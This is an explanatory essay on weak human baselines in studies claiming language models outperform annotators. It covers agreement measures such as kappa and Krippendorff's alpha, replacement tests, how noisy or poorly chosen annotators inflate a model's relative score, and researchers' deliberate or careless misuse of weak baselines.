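# Weak human baselines and the claim that a language model outperforms annotators

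## Annotators, agreement and the claim that a model does better

Annotators are people who label items such as texts, images or recordings. Researchers use these labels to train and evaluate machine-learning systems and, in medicine, psychology and social science, to draw findings directly. Large language models now do a growing share of annotation, and several studies have reported that they do it better than people.

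A claim that a model outperforms annotators compares the model with a human baseline, which can be low for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. The annotators may have had no training, no aptitude for the task, or no shared understanding of the labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators, and they listed deliberately choosing weak annotators as a potential misuse of it. A model that beats weak annotators may also be better than good ones, but the comparison gives no reason to think so.

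### A small labelling task

Suppose an annotator reads 100 restaurant reviews and answers, yes or no, whether each reviewer likes the food. The annotator follows a page of guidelines for the cases that somebody foresaw (for example, praise for the dessert alone counts as a yes) and uses their own judgement for the rest.

For CEBaB, one of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, annotators read restaurant reviews and marked the sentiment towards food, service, noise and ambiance as positive, negative or unknown. For other datasets, annotators answered 22 yes/no questions about how a news article frames climate change, rated machine-written summaries from 1 to 5, or picked the better of two chatbot conversations.

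Someone can label a hundred reviews in an afternoon, but labelling a hundred thousand requires a budget. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, call human annotation one of the slowest and most expensive stages in building AI systems. A language model is attractive because a researcher can put the guidelines and a review into a prompt, record the label, and repeat this for as many reviews as the budget allows. Calderon and colleagues add that models avoid fatigue and the misreading of guidelines. The claim about guidelines seems generous, since they also cite evidence that models amplify biases and struggle where a task needs deep context or specialist knowledge, which means models can get the guidelines wrong in their own ways.

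### Where the right answer comes from

Deciding whether a label is right requires a reference to check it against. Some tasks have one, such as code that can be run or an exam with an answer key, but most annotation tasks don't. When people judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, no fact outside human opinion determines the answer, and as Omar and colleagues put it, human judgement defines the correct label. Even in the restaurant task, only the reviewer knows whether she liked the food, and the annotators can't ask her. Omar and colleagues single out one exception among the 20 datasets they assembled. In CIFAR-10H, many people sorted small photographs into ten categories, and the images already had labels from an earlier dataset. The average annotator matched those original labels 94 percent of the time.

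Everywhere else, researchers have to build the reference label from people's judgments. Careful projects have several experts discuss each item until they reach a consensus, but few have the resources to do this. More commonly, several annotators label each item independently, and the reference is the label chosen by majority vote. Calderon and colleagues break ties by picking one of the tied labels at random, and for numerical ratings they use the mean.

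A majority vote discards minority labels, even though the minority sometimes notices something the other annotators missed. Calderon and colleagues note that in hate-speech labelling, often only one sensitive annotator, frequently from an under-represented group, spots the offensive content. Some studies therefore measure the disagreement itself. But most users of annotations want one label per item to train or score a model, so they usually take the majority vote.

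Individual annotators therefore fall short of the vote too. Suppose three people label the 100 reviews and one of them, Chloe, is outvoted on 12. Her accuracy against the majority is 0.88, although nobody has shown that any of her labels were wrong. If a model also scores 0.88 against the same vote, that number alone doesn't show whether the model did well. The highest score that anyone could reasonably expect depends on the task, as Omar and colleagues point out, and without knowing it one cannot tell a good score from a poor one. Studies report a human baseline, such as Chloe's 0.88, to give the model's score a point of comparison, so the result depends heavily on who the annotators are.

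### Crowd workers, trained annotators and experts

Researchers recruit crowd workers in large numbers, usually through an online marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to do small tasks for small payments. Most have no background in the subject, and each may label only a few items.

Trained annotators have had instruction or practice in the particular task. Calderon and colleagues call them "skilled" and include undergraduates and trained workers in this group. Four people with backgrounds in social and political science annotated the climate articles on site after a long training phase.

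Experts know the subject already. The people who rated the machine-written summaries had themselves published papers on summarization.

Calderon and colleagues expect experts to be more reliable than trained annotators, and trained annotators more reliable than crowd workers. They advise using experts wherever possible and highly trained crowd workers at least. Their ranking makes sense only when everyone is doing the same task. In their own data, crowd workers labelling restaurant reviews gave matching labels in 86 percent of pairwise comparisons, while experts choosing between chatbot conversations did so in 66 percent, because the restaurant question is easier.

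The labels "skilled" and "expert" also leave out a good deal about who the annotators were. One of the ten datasets consists of images of skin lesions, scored for asymmetry, ragged borders, colour and other features that matter for diagnosing melanoma. Calderon and colleagues class its annotators, who were undergraduates on a medical-imaging project, as skilled. A model that outperformed them would have done better than students, but the data can't show whether it would do better than a dermatologist because no dermatologist scored the images.

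### Measuring agreement

Without an answer key, researchers measure how consistently annotators label the same items, which is called inter-annotator agreement. If two people who cannot see each other's labels keep giving the same ones, they have probably understood the guidelines in the same way.

Say that Ana and Ben each label the 100 reviews, with these results:

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
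|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: yes** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Ana: no** | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement, or observed agreement:

A_o = (items on which both gave the same label) / (all items)

Ana and Ben agree on 45 + 25 = 70 reviews, so A_o = 0.70.

Percent agreement is misleading because it includes agreement that would occur by chance. Two annotators who choose labels at random will agree on half of all yes/no questions, but on only a third of questions with three labels, so chance inflates percent agreement more when there are few labels. The effect is even larger when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, give the example of a dialogue in which 95 percent of utterances are statements and 5 percent are requests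 for information. Two annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 of the utterances, so an observed agreement of 90 percent, which looks high, is slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes chance out:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Here A_e is the agreement expected by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the difference between perfect agreement and chance, and the top is the difference between the annotators' actual agreement and chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

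To get A_e, Cohen assumed that each annotator keeps to his or her own habits. Ana says yes to 60 reviews in 100, and so does Ben. If both gave out labels at those rates with their eyes shut, they would both say yes on 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the reviews and both say no on 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and

κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375

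So 70 percent agreement is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa depends on how often each annotator uses each label as well as on how often they match. In a table from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators also agree on 70 items out of 100. One puts 30 items in the first category and the other puts 40 there. Chance agreement is 0.54, and kappa is about 0.348.

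Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. With three or more, even percent agreement needs a new definition, because some annotators will agree on an item while others don't. The usual method is to count the pairs of annotators who agree. If Ana and Ben say yes to a review and Chloe says no, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that review is 1/3. The average over all the reviews is the group's observed agreement, which one can then correct for chance as before.

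Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed within items, and D_e is the disagreement one would expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items. For two annotators and a yes/no question, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n_yes × n_no)

where n is the number of labels in total, d is the number of items on which the annotators differ, and n_yes and n_no are the numbers of yes and no labels. Ana and Ben gave 200 labels, 120 of them yes and 80 no, and they differed on 30 reviews. That makes α = 1 − (199 × 30) / (120 × 80) ≈ 0.378, a hair above their kappa. The gap comes from a correction for sample size. Put 200 where the formula has 199, and the answer is 0.375 exactly.

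Alpha has no advantage over kappa on a table this tidy. It is more useful on the messier data that annotation projects tend to produce, because it works with any number of annotators, allows for missing labels, and can count a near miss as less serious than a wide one. One of Krippendorff's examples has four annotators and twelve items, with seven of the 48 possible labels missing. One item received only one label, which can't be compared with another, so it is excluded and 40 labels remain. The labels run from 1 to 5. If they are treated as categories, so that every mismatch counts the same, alpha is 0.743. If they are treated as points on a scale and each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, 1 against 4 counts nine times as much as 1 against 2, and alpha for the same labels is 0.849. A study that reports alpha should therefore also report which version it used.

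Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio remark that two witnesses can share a prejudice. More importantly, a kappa or alpha for a group of people doesn't measure a model's performance. To show that a model did better than the group, a study has to score both against the same standard.

### What "better than annotators" can mean

The claim that a model does better than annotators can refer to three different findings. The model may have matched an outside answer key more often, its labels may have been closer to a trusted expert's, or it may have agreed with a group of annotators better than the group's own members did. These findings establish different things, and a poor set of annotators can distort some of them more than others.

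In the most familiar kind of comparison, models and people are both scored against an independent answer key. Calderon and colleagues cite two examples. Schubert and colleagues (2023) tested language models on a neurology exam like those specialists take for certification, and one model answered 85.0 percent of the questions correctly, against a human average of 73.8 percent. Luo and colleagues (2024) had models and human experts predict the outcomes of neuroscience experiments. The models averaged 81.4 percent and the experts 63.4 percent. Because the right answers in both studies did not come from the people being tested, a poor human performance would not have changed the models' own scores.

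A model can score above the human average even when most of the humans did better than it. Calderon and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model "outperforms humans" because the one low score pulls the human average down to 60.

Researchers measure closeness to an expert when they have one person whose labels they trust and that person has time to label only a few items. In Calderon and colleagues' version, the expert labels a small part of the data, and the researchers must decide whether a model or newly recruited non-experts should label the rest. The model and the non-experts each label the expert's items and get one point for every label that matches the expert's. Suppose the researcher who wrote the restaurant guidelines labels all 100 reviews, the model matches her on 88 and a student matches her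 on 80. Then the model is the better substitute for her among the candidates she tried.

The model's lead over the student does not show that it is as good as the researcher. Her labels are the answer key, so she scores 100 out of 100 whatever she writes down, and no model can score higher. When she mislabels a review, a model that labels it correctly loses a point. The size of the model's lead also depends on which student she hired, since the student's 80 is the only human score in the comparison.

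When there is neither an answer key nor an expert, the measure to use is agreement with a group of annotators. But each annotator's own labels then form part of the standard she is judged by. Calderon and colleagues avoid this by leaving out one annotator at a time and comparing both that person's label and the model's with the labels of the rest. Suppose that on one review Ana says yes, Ben says yes, Chloe says no, and the model's label is yes. When Chloe is left out, the model agrees with both remaining annotators and Chloe agrees with neither, so the model does better. When Ana is left out, the remaining labels are Ben's yes and Chloe's no, so the model and Ana each match one and tie. A tie counts for the model when estimating how often it does at least as well as an annotator, and for the annotator when estimating how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. Repeating this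 for every review and every annotator gives an estimate of how often the model represents the group at least as well as one of its members does.

Calderon and colleagues prove that for yes/no and other categorical labels, a model gets a perfect score on this measure by always giving the majority vote. If the annotator left out voted with the majority, the model's label is the same as hers and they tie. If she voted against it, removing her takes a vote away from her own label and none from the majority's, so the model matches more of the remaining annotators than she does. The model would therefore equal or beat every annotator on every item just by predicting what most of them would say, without knowing more about restaurants than they do.

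A sarcastic review shows how the three findings can differ. Suppose a reviewer writes, "The soup was so good that I left most of it for the next guest," and would say, if asked, that she hated it. The expert and Chloe label it no. Ana and Ben miss the joke and label it yes, and so does the model. The model is wrong and Chloe is right, both by the reviewer's own account and by the expert's label. But the model beats Chloe on agreement with the group, because Ana and Ben chose the same label as the model. A single review proves nothing, and a decent group will get most jokes. But if the annotators share a blind spot, a model scores better on this measure for having it too. Omar and colleagues concede that their own procedure cannot detect errors that the model and the annotators have in common.

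### Better, and good enough to replace

Whether a model may replace human annotators is a different question from whether it outperforms them. Model labels cost far less than human ones, so a researcher may reasonably accept labels that are a little worse. Replacement tests, the statistical procedures for this decision, therefore include a margin, which is the amount by which a model can fall short of humans and still pass. Calderon and colleagues tell researchers to set the margin to zero if they want to show that a model outperforms people. With any larger margin, a model can pass while being somewhat worse than the annotators.

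Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets. With their default prompting, models passed the test for replacing an annotator in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. In 12 of those 71, agreement within the panel of annotators fell when the model's label replaced a person's. The drop was within the test's margin, so replacement was still justified by the test's standard, but it would be a mistake to report any of those 12 as a model outperforming annotators.

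Conversely, beating the undergraduates on skin lesions does not show that a model is fit to label images for a clinic, because the undergraduates may not have been fit to do it either. Omar and colleagues make this point about the extreme case, where annotators agree with one another hardly more than they would by chance. A model that passes can then replace them without changing much, because there was little in their labels to preserve.

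## What makes a human baseline weak, and when using one is misuse

Calderon and colleagues warn of a misuse: "intentionally comparing the LLM against weak human annotators" to show that the model outperforms them and to justify using it. Choosing weak annotators also saves the researcher work, because in the paper's simulations good annotators are harder for a model to beat, and the researcher has to collect more labelled items before the model can pass.

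For the ordinary version of the test, Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report inter-annotator agreement and, if it is low, to set a smaller margin and label more items. In the version with one trusted expert, inconsistent or unqualified non-experts can make a model look good, and they admit that "our procedure cannot fully prevent such misuse". Probably no statistical procedure could, because the test uses only the labels, and an honest project that hired the same people would produce the same ones. They therefore ask researchers to describe their annotators and publish the annotations, and ask readers to be suspicious of results from annotators who look unsuitable.

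### From a score to a claim about people

Suppose the researcher with the restaurant reviews hires three students instead of one, and they average 80 against her labels to the model's 88. She reports that the model outperforms human annotators. Her reasoning, written out, is:

1. The model scored higher than these three students.
2. The students are typical of the people she means by "human annotators".
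3. The students worked under fair conditions.
4. So the model does better than such people.

If the students are a weak baseline, the statement about the scores of 88 and 80 is still true, but the students either aren't typical of the people she means or didn't get a fair chance. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review of what goes wrong in machine-learning experiments, makes a similar point about baselines in general: an inferior baseline doesn't change the new model's result, but it can change whether the new model appears better.

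A human baseline is weak when it is lower than the people named in the claim would achieve under fair conditions. The effect on the comparison is simple addition:

observed lead = real lead + shortfall

The real lead is the model's score minus the score that the people named in the claim would get under fair conditions. The shortfall is how far the study's annotators scored below those people. The researcher observed a lead of 8 points, with the model at 88 and her annotators at 80. If properly chosen and trained annotators would score 83, the shortfall is 3 and the model leads by 5. If they would score 93, the shortfall is 13 and the model trails by 5. She has measured only the observed lead, so her claim could be true or false.

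In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) reviewed the human baselines of popular language benchmarks and found no real evidence that the models of the time were superhuman. They added that without properly run comparisons, nobody could claim that humans were still better either.

A comparison can be unfair even when people and the model work under identical conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposed framework for comparing AI systems with people, calls for giving both the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. But the model gets the guidelines again with every review and never tires, while a student may read them once in the morning and be labelling from memory by the afternoon. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues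 (2022) advise researchers to limit how much participants have to remember, and to avoid tiring them unless fatigue is what the study is about. They add that a comparison can also be unfair to the algorithm, which may lack the lifetime of experience that people bring to a task.

Both kinds of fault also occur outside annotation. *Tampered ML* (2026) took experiment designs from published papers, added flaws to them, and asked language models to pick out the sound version. In one type of flawed design, the baseline or measure doesn't match the claim. In another, one side gets an advantage, such as more information, more tuning or a more lenient scoring rule.

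### How the human side gets weaker

The most direct way to weaken a baseline is to recruit people who are poor at the task. Researchers can do this unintentionally, since they often use whoever is easy to get. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives graduate students and collaborators as examples, and argues that claims of "human-level" AI depend heavily on which humans were in the sample.

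Readers can't tell how annotators were recruited if the researchers write only that three people labelled the data. Cowley and colleagues examined a well-known report that models had outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard. They found that the published accounts of the human baselines left out basic details such as the number of participants, the recruitment method and the variation between people. In another study, the claim that a classifier exceeded human performance on images was based on a single annotator.

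Training matters even when the recruits are suitable. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) introduces a benchmark built around the weaknesses of language models and reports three estimates of undergraduate annotators' accuracy on it: 81 percent on their first 20 items, before training; an average of 90.2 percent on a 100-item test after training; and 96.7 percent in the actual annotation work. The whole rise can't be attributed to training, because the items and the scoring differed, and the last figure compares the annotators' first-round labels with a checked and revised version of the same work. Still, a model that scored 88 percent would have outperformed the annotators only before they were trained.

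Unequal guidelines can bias a comparison less visibly. Suppose the model's prompt includes the rule about praise for the dessert, the students get only the question, and six of the 100 reviews praise only the dessert. A student who reasonably answers no to all six loses six points for not knowing the rule, which accounts for most of the model's 8-point lead. A reader can catch this by comparing the prompt with the students' instructions if the researcher has published both. Declerck and colleagues found that benchmark creators often left out the human instructions.

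Low pay and hurry can also weaken a human baseline. The baselines in SuperGLUE came from several projects with different pay. Crowd workers on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, averaged $3.60 an hour, while those whom SuperGLUE's own creators hired for other tasks got $23.75. People scored 91.7 on ReCoRD, and the best of the leading models scored 96.4. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay explains part of the gap, which is plausible, but they don't have scores for the same task at a better wage. For SQuAD, another reading test, the researchers paid $9 an hour and advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each.

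Equipment can also weaken a baseline. Cowley and colleagues note that people on crowdsourcing platforms have screens of different sizes, which matters when images are small or blurry. Someone who judges the border of a skin lesion on a phone is at a disadvantage that won't appear in a table of results. Haste and bad equipment may lower agreement among the annotators, but a reader can't tell from a low agreement figure which was the cause, or work out wages or screen sizes from a file of labels.

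Choices that researchers make after seeing the results are harder still to detect. One of the five undergraduates in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* failed a follow-up test. The average after training was 90.2 percent with that person included and 92.5 percent without them, so a model that scored 91 percent would have beaten the average only if that person was included. Dropping inattentive annotators is good practice, and Cowley and colleagues recommend it, but a researcher who decides whom to drop after seeing the model's score can determine whether the model outperforms the humans.

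The scoring method also affects the human baseline. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the baseline is a majority vote, which cancels out individual mistakes. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it is an average of individual scores. For the first version of SQuAD, the researchers scored one arbitrary annotator's answers against everyone else's, which Declerck and colleagues think probably understated human performance. A careful paper will state its scoring rule but may not mention others that the researcher tried first.

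Declerck and colleagues say the most glaring problem is that people and models often answered different test items. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, people answered 100, about 3 percent of the test set. This seems a lesser fault than the others, because a random sample makes the baseline imprecise but doesn't favour either side. With 89 right out of 100, the 95 percent margin of error is about 6 points either way, and the best of the leading models was only 3.4 points ahead, so sampling error could easily account for the gap. The baseline would be weak if someone had picked the 100 questions that people find hardest.

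Researchers can also deliberately make a baseline strong. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement about which experiments to run, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted every task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is probably stronger than a typical expert's performance. A model that beats it has outperformed well-prepared and well-equipped experts, though a model that falls short may still be as good as most people in the field.

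### Hard cases

A company that needs a hundred thousand reviews labelled may have only two options, a model or crowd workers. If it tries both on a few hundred reviews and the model does better, the crowd workers are not a weak baseline, even if they did badly, because they are the people the company would otherwise hire. Calderon and colleagues designed their single-expert version for choices like this, and they think a model should pass when it is the more reliable option.

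Medicine has a similar rule for choosing what to compare a new drug with. In *Views of European Drug Development Stakeholders on Treatment Optimization*, 12 of the 16 interviewees who addressed the question wanted new drugs compared with standard care or the best available alternative. On this view, the comparison was valid only if the control treatment matched ordinary practice, regardless of how easy that treatment was to beat. By the same logic, the company should give the crowd workers in its trial the same pay and instructions as on the real job.

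Now suppose the company's press office announces that AI is better than humans at understanding reviews. The labels and scores are the same, but the baseline has become weak, because "humans" includes many people who would have done better than hurried crowd workers. Whether a baseline is weak depends on the claim as well as on the annotators. Calderon and colleagues cite a headline by Hadhazy (2023), "ChatGPT Out-scores Medical Students on Clinical Care Exam Questions", which at least names the group that ChatGPT outscored. The same exam results would not support the headline if it said "doctors" instead of "medical students".

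Anyone making a claim about humans in general has to decide which humans to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That sample would work well for restaurant reviews but would be useless for skin lesions, because laypeople aren't asked to diagnose melanoma.

Lack of money is a common and honest reason for a weak baseline. Expert judgement is expensive, and Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that it is also hard to scale up. A researcher who planned to train annotators for two days may be able to afford only an hour. Her baseline is then weak for any claim about trained annotators, however good her intentions, but she can report this limitation.

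*Human vs. Muppet* (2019) set a good precedent by calling its human baselines for GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, "a conservative estimate" in its subtitle, so readers know that people could probably do better. The crowd workers practised on 20 examples per task and needed only 65 percent correct to qualify, a threshold the researchers deliberately kept low, just to encourage reasonable effort. But later work can easily drop such a label. SuperGLUE reused the figure for one task, 93.6 percent, and the results that Declerck and colleagues reproduce list it simply as a human baseline.

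Another honest option is to skip the human comparison. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) scored models against existing labels from highly qualified experts and recruited no new annotators, partly because newcomers might have made the comparison unfair. It therefore makes no claim that models outperform people, which seems better than making a meaningless one.

Discarded pilots are harder to detect. Suppose a researcher runs two pilots with similar recruits and identical training. One group scores 90, the other 80, and the model scores 88. She reports only the second pilot. Her description of those annotators will look normal, because they did badly only by chance. If pilot scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, the worse of two pilots will on average fall about 2.3 points below the true mean, and the worst of five about 4.7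 points below it.

Keeping the lower pilot is sometimes legitimate. Cowley and colleagues recommend small pilots so that researchers can find and fix confusing instructions or technical faults, and researchers should then report the group that worked after the fix, even if it scored lower. The choice becomes a problem when the model's score influences it. One safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and exclusion rules before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that this works poorly for the model's side of a study because a researcher can run a released model at once, and as often as she likes, before she registers anything. Human annotators are slower and cost money each time, so preregistration should work better for them, as long as the researcher also registers her pilots.

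Finally, careful people can disagree because the question has no single answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) paid 117 people $15 an hour to answer questions from nine benchmarks, most of them about subjective matters such as irony and moral permissibility. On average, people matched the benchmarks' official labels 69.7 percent of the time. When distinguishing supportive from unsupportive language, they matched 45 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Participants rated the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" fairly supportive, at 69 out of 100 on average, but its official label was "unsupportive". A model that reproduced every official label would beat these people by 30 points on average. Yet the official labels look doubtful, and the participants aren't a weak baseline for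 a claim about ordinary people, who would presumably answer in much the same way.

In real projects, it is often hard to tell whether a human baseline is weak. The annotators in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) marked evaluative language in texts after a semester of training with homework and group discussion. Their agreement was still too low for the labels to be reliable training data. The task may be subjective, but the guidelines also did not make clear whether to mark implicit evaluations as well as explicit ones, and none of the annotators was a native speaker of English. Better guidelines or different annotators might have done better, so this group could be a weak baseline despite its training.

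### Deliberate, careless and legitimate use

Using a weak baseline is misuse when someone uses it to support a claim that it can't support. The misuse is deliberate if that person knows that the annotators fall short of the people named in the claim and picks them, or keeps quiet about them, for that reason, and careless if the person never checks. Legitimate uses include a pilot to test the software, a baseline that the researchers openly call conservative, and a claim limited to the people who took part. Being open about the results also helps. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), for example, repeats Calderon and colleagues' warning that their test is unreliable when human agreement is low, and applies it to its own findings.

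Carelessness probably explains many weak baselines. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examines machine-learning methods for solving equations that describe fluids, where the baselines are standard numerical methods, not people. It attributes weak baselines partly to ignorance, since machine-learning researchers often don't know the field well or realize how difficult and important it is to choose a strong baseline. It also attributes them to researchers' freedom to choose, combined with a publication system that rewards positive results. Studies with flattering comparisons are the ones that get into good journals, so weak baselines can result without anybody intending to deceive. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* adds that researchers sometimes copy an earlier experimental design, including its weak baseline, without questioning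 it.

Readers can't tell from a study's results whether its human baseline was made weak on purpose. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) deals with a related problem, in which a social scientist's choice of model settings for annotation decides whether a finding is statistically significant. It treats intentional and accidental cases separately, although the final result looks the same in both. Similarly, a researcher might use three untrained, poorly paid students because she wanted the model to win, had run out of money, or copied the set-up from an earlier paper. To show that she weakened the baseline on purpose, an investigator would need evidence beyond the results, such as an email, a hidden pilot, or a registered plan that she abandoned once the scores came in.

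Bias is easier to establish across many studies than in a single one. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* covers 157 trials from three leading medical journals. Industry-funded trials were more likely to compare the drug with a placebo or with nothing, and they reported positive results more often. Earlier research had found no difference in methodological quality between industry-funded and other trials, so the usual quality checks don't explain the bias. This is good evidence that funding influences which comparisons people make, but it doesn't prove bias in any one trial, since a placebo is often a sensible control.

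Formal rules on misconduct don't help much either. For research funded by the US Public Health Service, a finding of misconduct requires the person to have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The National Law Review quotes the new definition of "recklessly" as acting "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". According to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*, institutions must apply the new rule to allegations they receive from January 1, 2026. Hiding a pilot in which people did well might count as falsification, but hiring poor annotators and reporting their scores truthfully hardly could, even if the researcher hired them to lose. Readers are therefore better off asking whether the annotators can support the claim than what the researcher intended. A decent description of the annotators is often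 enough to answer the first question.

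## How noisy annotators raise a model's relative score

On most tasks the annotators also supply the reference labels, so their mistakes lower the model's score as well as their own. But careless labeling lowers the annotators' agreement with one another faster than it lowers their agreement with the model, so the model's score still rises relative to theirs.

### One model and two groups of annotators

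Suppose annotators label the main topic of restaurant reviews as food, service, price or location, and each review has a true label. An annotator guesses with probability h, her noise level, and otherwise gives the true label. When she guesses, she picks each label with probability equal to its share of the reviews. The model does the same with noise level f, and all guesses are independent. Psychometricians have used guessing models like this since the 1970s.

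Take two annotators with the same h. With probability (1 − h)² neither of them guesses, and they agree. Otherwise at least one is guessing, so they agree only by luck, with probability A_e, the chance agreement that kappa corrects for. Their observed agreement is

A_o = (1 − h)² + [1 − (1 − h)²] × A_e

Subtracting A_e and dividing by 1 − A_e, as kappa requires, leaves

κ(annotator, annotator) = (1 − h)²

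The same steps for the model and one annotator give

κ(model, annotator) = (1 − h) × (1 − f)

The model therefore "beats human agreement" exactly when f is smaller than h. The number of labels and their frequencies drop out.

If the four topics are equally common, a guess is right one time in four. A model with f = 0.3 is then right on 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 77.5 percent of the reviews. The table compares this model with a careful group of annotators and a careless one.

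| | Careful annotators (h = 0.1) | Careless annotators (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy of the model | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Kappa between model and annotator | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The model is the same in both columns. It scores higher than the annotators only in the second, even though its agreement with them is much lower there. Noise lowers the annotators' kappa more than the model's because the annotators' kappa compares two noisy sets of labels, while the model's kappa includes only one.

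The model is more accurate than the careless group, but the careful group would have beaten it by 15 points. The ranking reverses at h = 0.3, where two annotators have a kappa of 0.49. Any group with a lower kappa, including Ana and Ben at 0.375, would score below this model.

A reader who knows both kappas can correct for this effect by dividing the model's kappa by the square root of the annotators' kappa. This gives 0.63/0.9 = 0.7 for the careful group and 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 for the careless one, which equals 1 − f in both cases. The correction assumes that errors are as independent as they are in this example, but real errors are less so.

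### What more votes do

If annotators make independent errors, a majority vote is much more accurate than a single annotator. With ties broken at random, the majority label is right about 74 percent of the time for three careless annotators and about 84 percent for five. The model, at 77.5 percent, is more accurate than one careless annotator or a vote of three, but less accurate than a vote of five.

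A researcher can therefore change the result by choosing how many annotators from the same pool label each review. Someone who wants the model to look better would compare it with single annotators. That comparison is fair if the model would replace one annotator per review, but not if the project would normally collect five labels and take a majority vote.

The vote also affects the model's score when it serves as the reference. The next table uses the careless annotators throughout.

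| Annotators in the reference vote | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote | 62.5% | 74% | 84% |
| Kappa of the model with the vote | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Kappa of one further annotator with the vote | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Kappa of a second, separate vote of the same size with the vote | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Every figure rises with the number of votes because the reference gets closer to the truth. A study can mislead by reporting the model's agreement with a vote of five annotators, 0.55, next to the agreement between two individual annotators, 0.25. Much of the model's apparent more than twofold advantage comes from scoring it against a cleaner reference. Against the same vote, a sixth annotator would score 0.39, and a second group of five would score 0.62, which is higher than the model.

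### When people make the same mistakes

People who misunderstand a task often misunderstand it in the same way. Suppose a quarter of the reviews have a misleading headline that names one of the four topics at random, and all the annotators go by the headline. On the remaining reviews, each annotator independently guesses a third of the time. Each is still right on 62.5 percent of all reviews, as before, but they agree on every review with a misleading headline, so their kappa rises from 0.25 to 0.58.

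What happens to the model depends on whether the headlines mislead it too:

| | Model's accuracy | Kappa between annotators | Kappa between model and annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 77.5% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Annotators share errors, model's are independent | 77.5% | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Annotators and model share errors | 77.5% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| As in the row above, but the model ignores the headlines and gets those reviews right | 96% | 0.58 | 0.47 |

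In the second row, the model scores below annotators who are less accurate than it is. In the third, it scores well above them with no gain in accuracy, because it shares their weakness. The last row is the most worrying, because a researcher choosing between models by agreement would pick the worse one. A model that is right on 96 percent of the reviews falls short of human agreement, while one that is right on 77.5 percent exceeds it.

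Adding more votes can't correct errors that the annotators share. Five of these annotators voting together are right about 77 percent of the time, slightly less often than the original model, and no number of them would get above 81 percent. The square-root correction also fails, because it counts all agreement beyond chance as knowledge.

Real annotators can share strong rating habits. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowd workers rated separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's average had almost no correlation with the experts' average (0.006 to 0.072, depending on the quality rated). A language model's ratings correlated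 at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd's. Larger versions of the model agreed better with the experts, but no version agreed with the crowd.

The crowd's ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, which is what most users of such ratings want to know about. In this case the shared habit counted against the model. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right, and the experts followed a different protocol in which they could see one another's first scores during a second round. Still, both groups' averages were reliable by the usual measures, so correcting for random noise would not have ruled out either group as a reference.

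### Why agreement is not a ceiling

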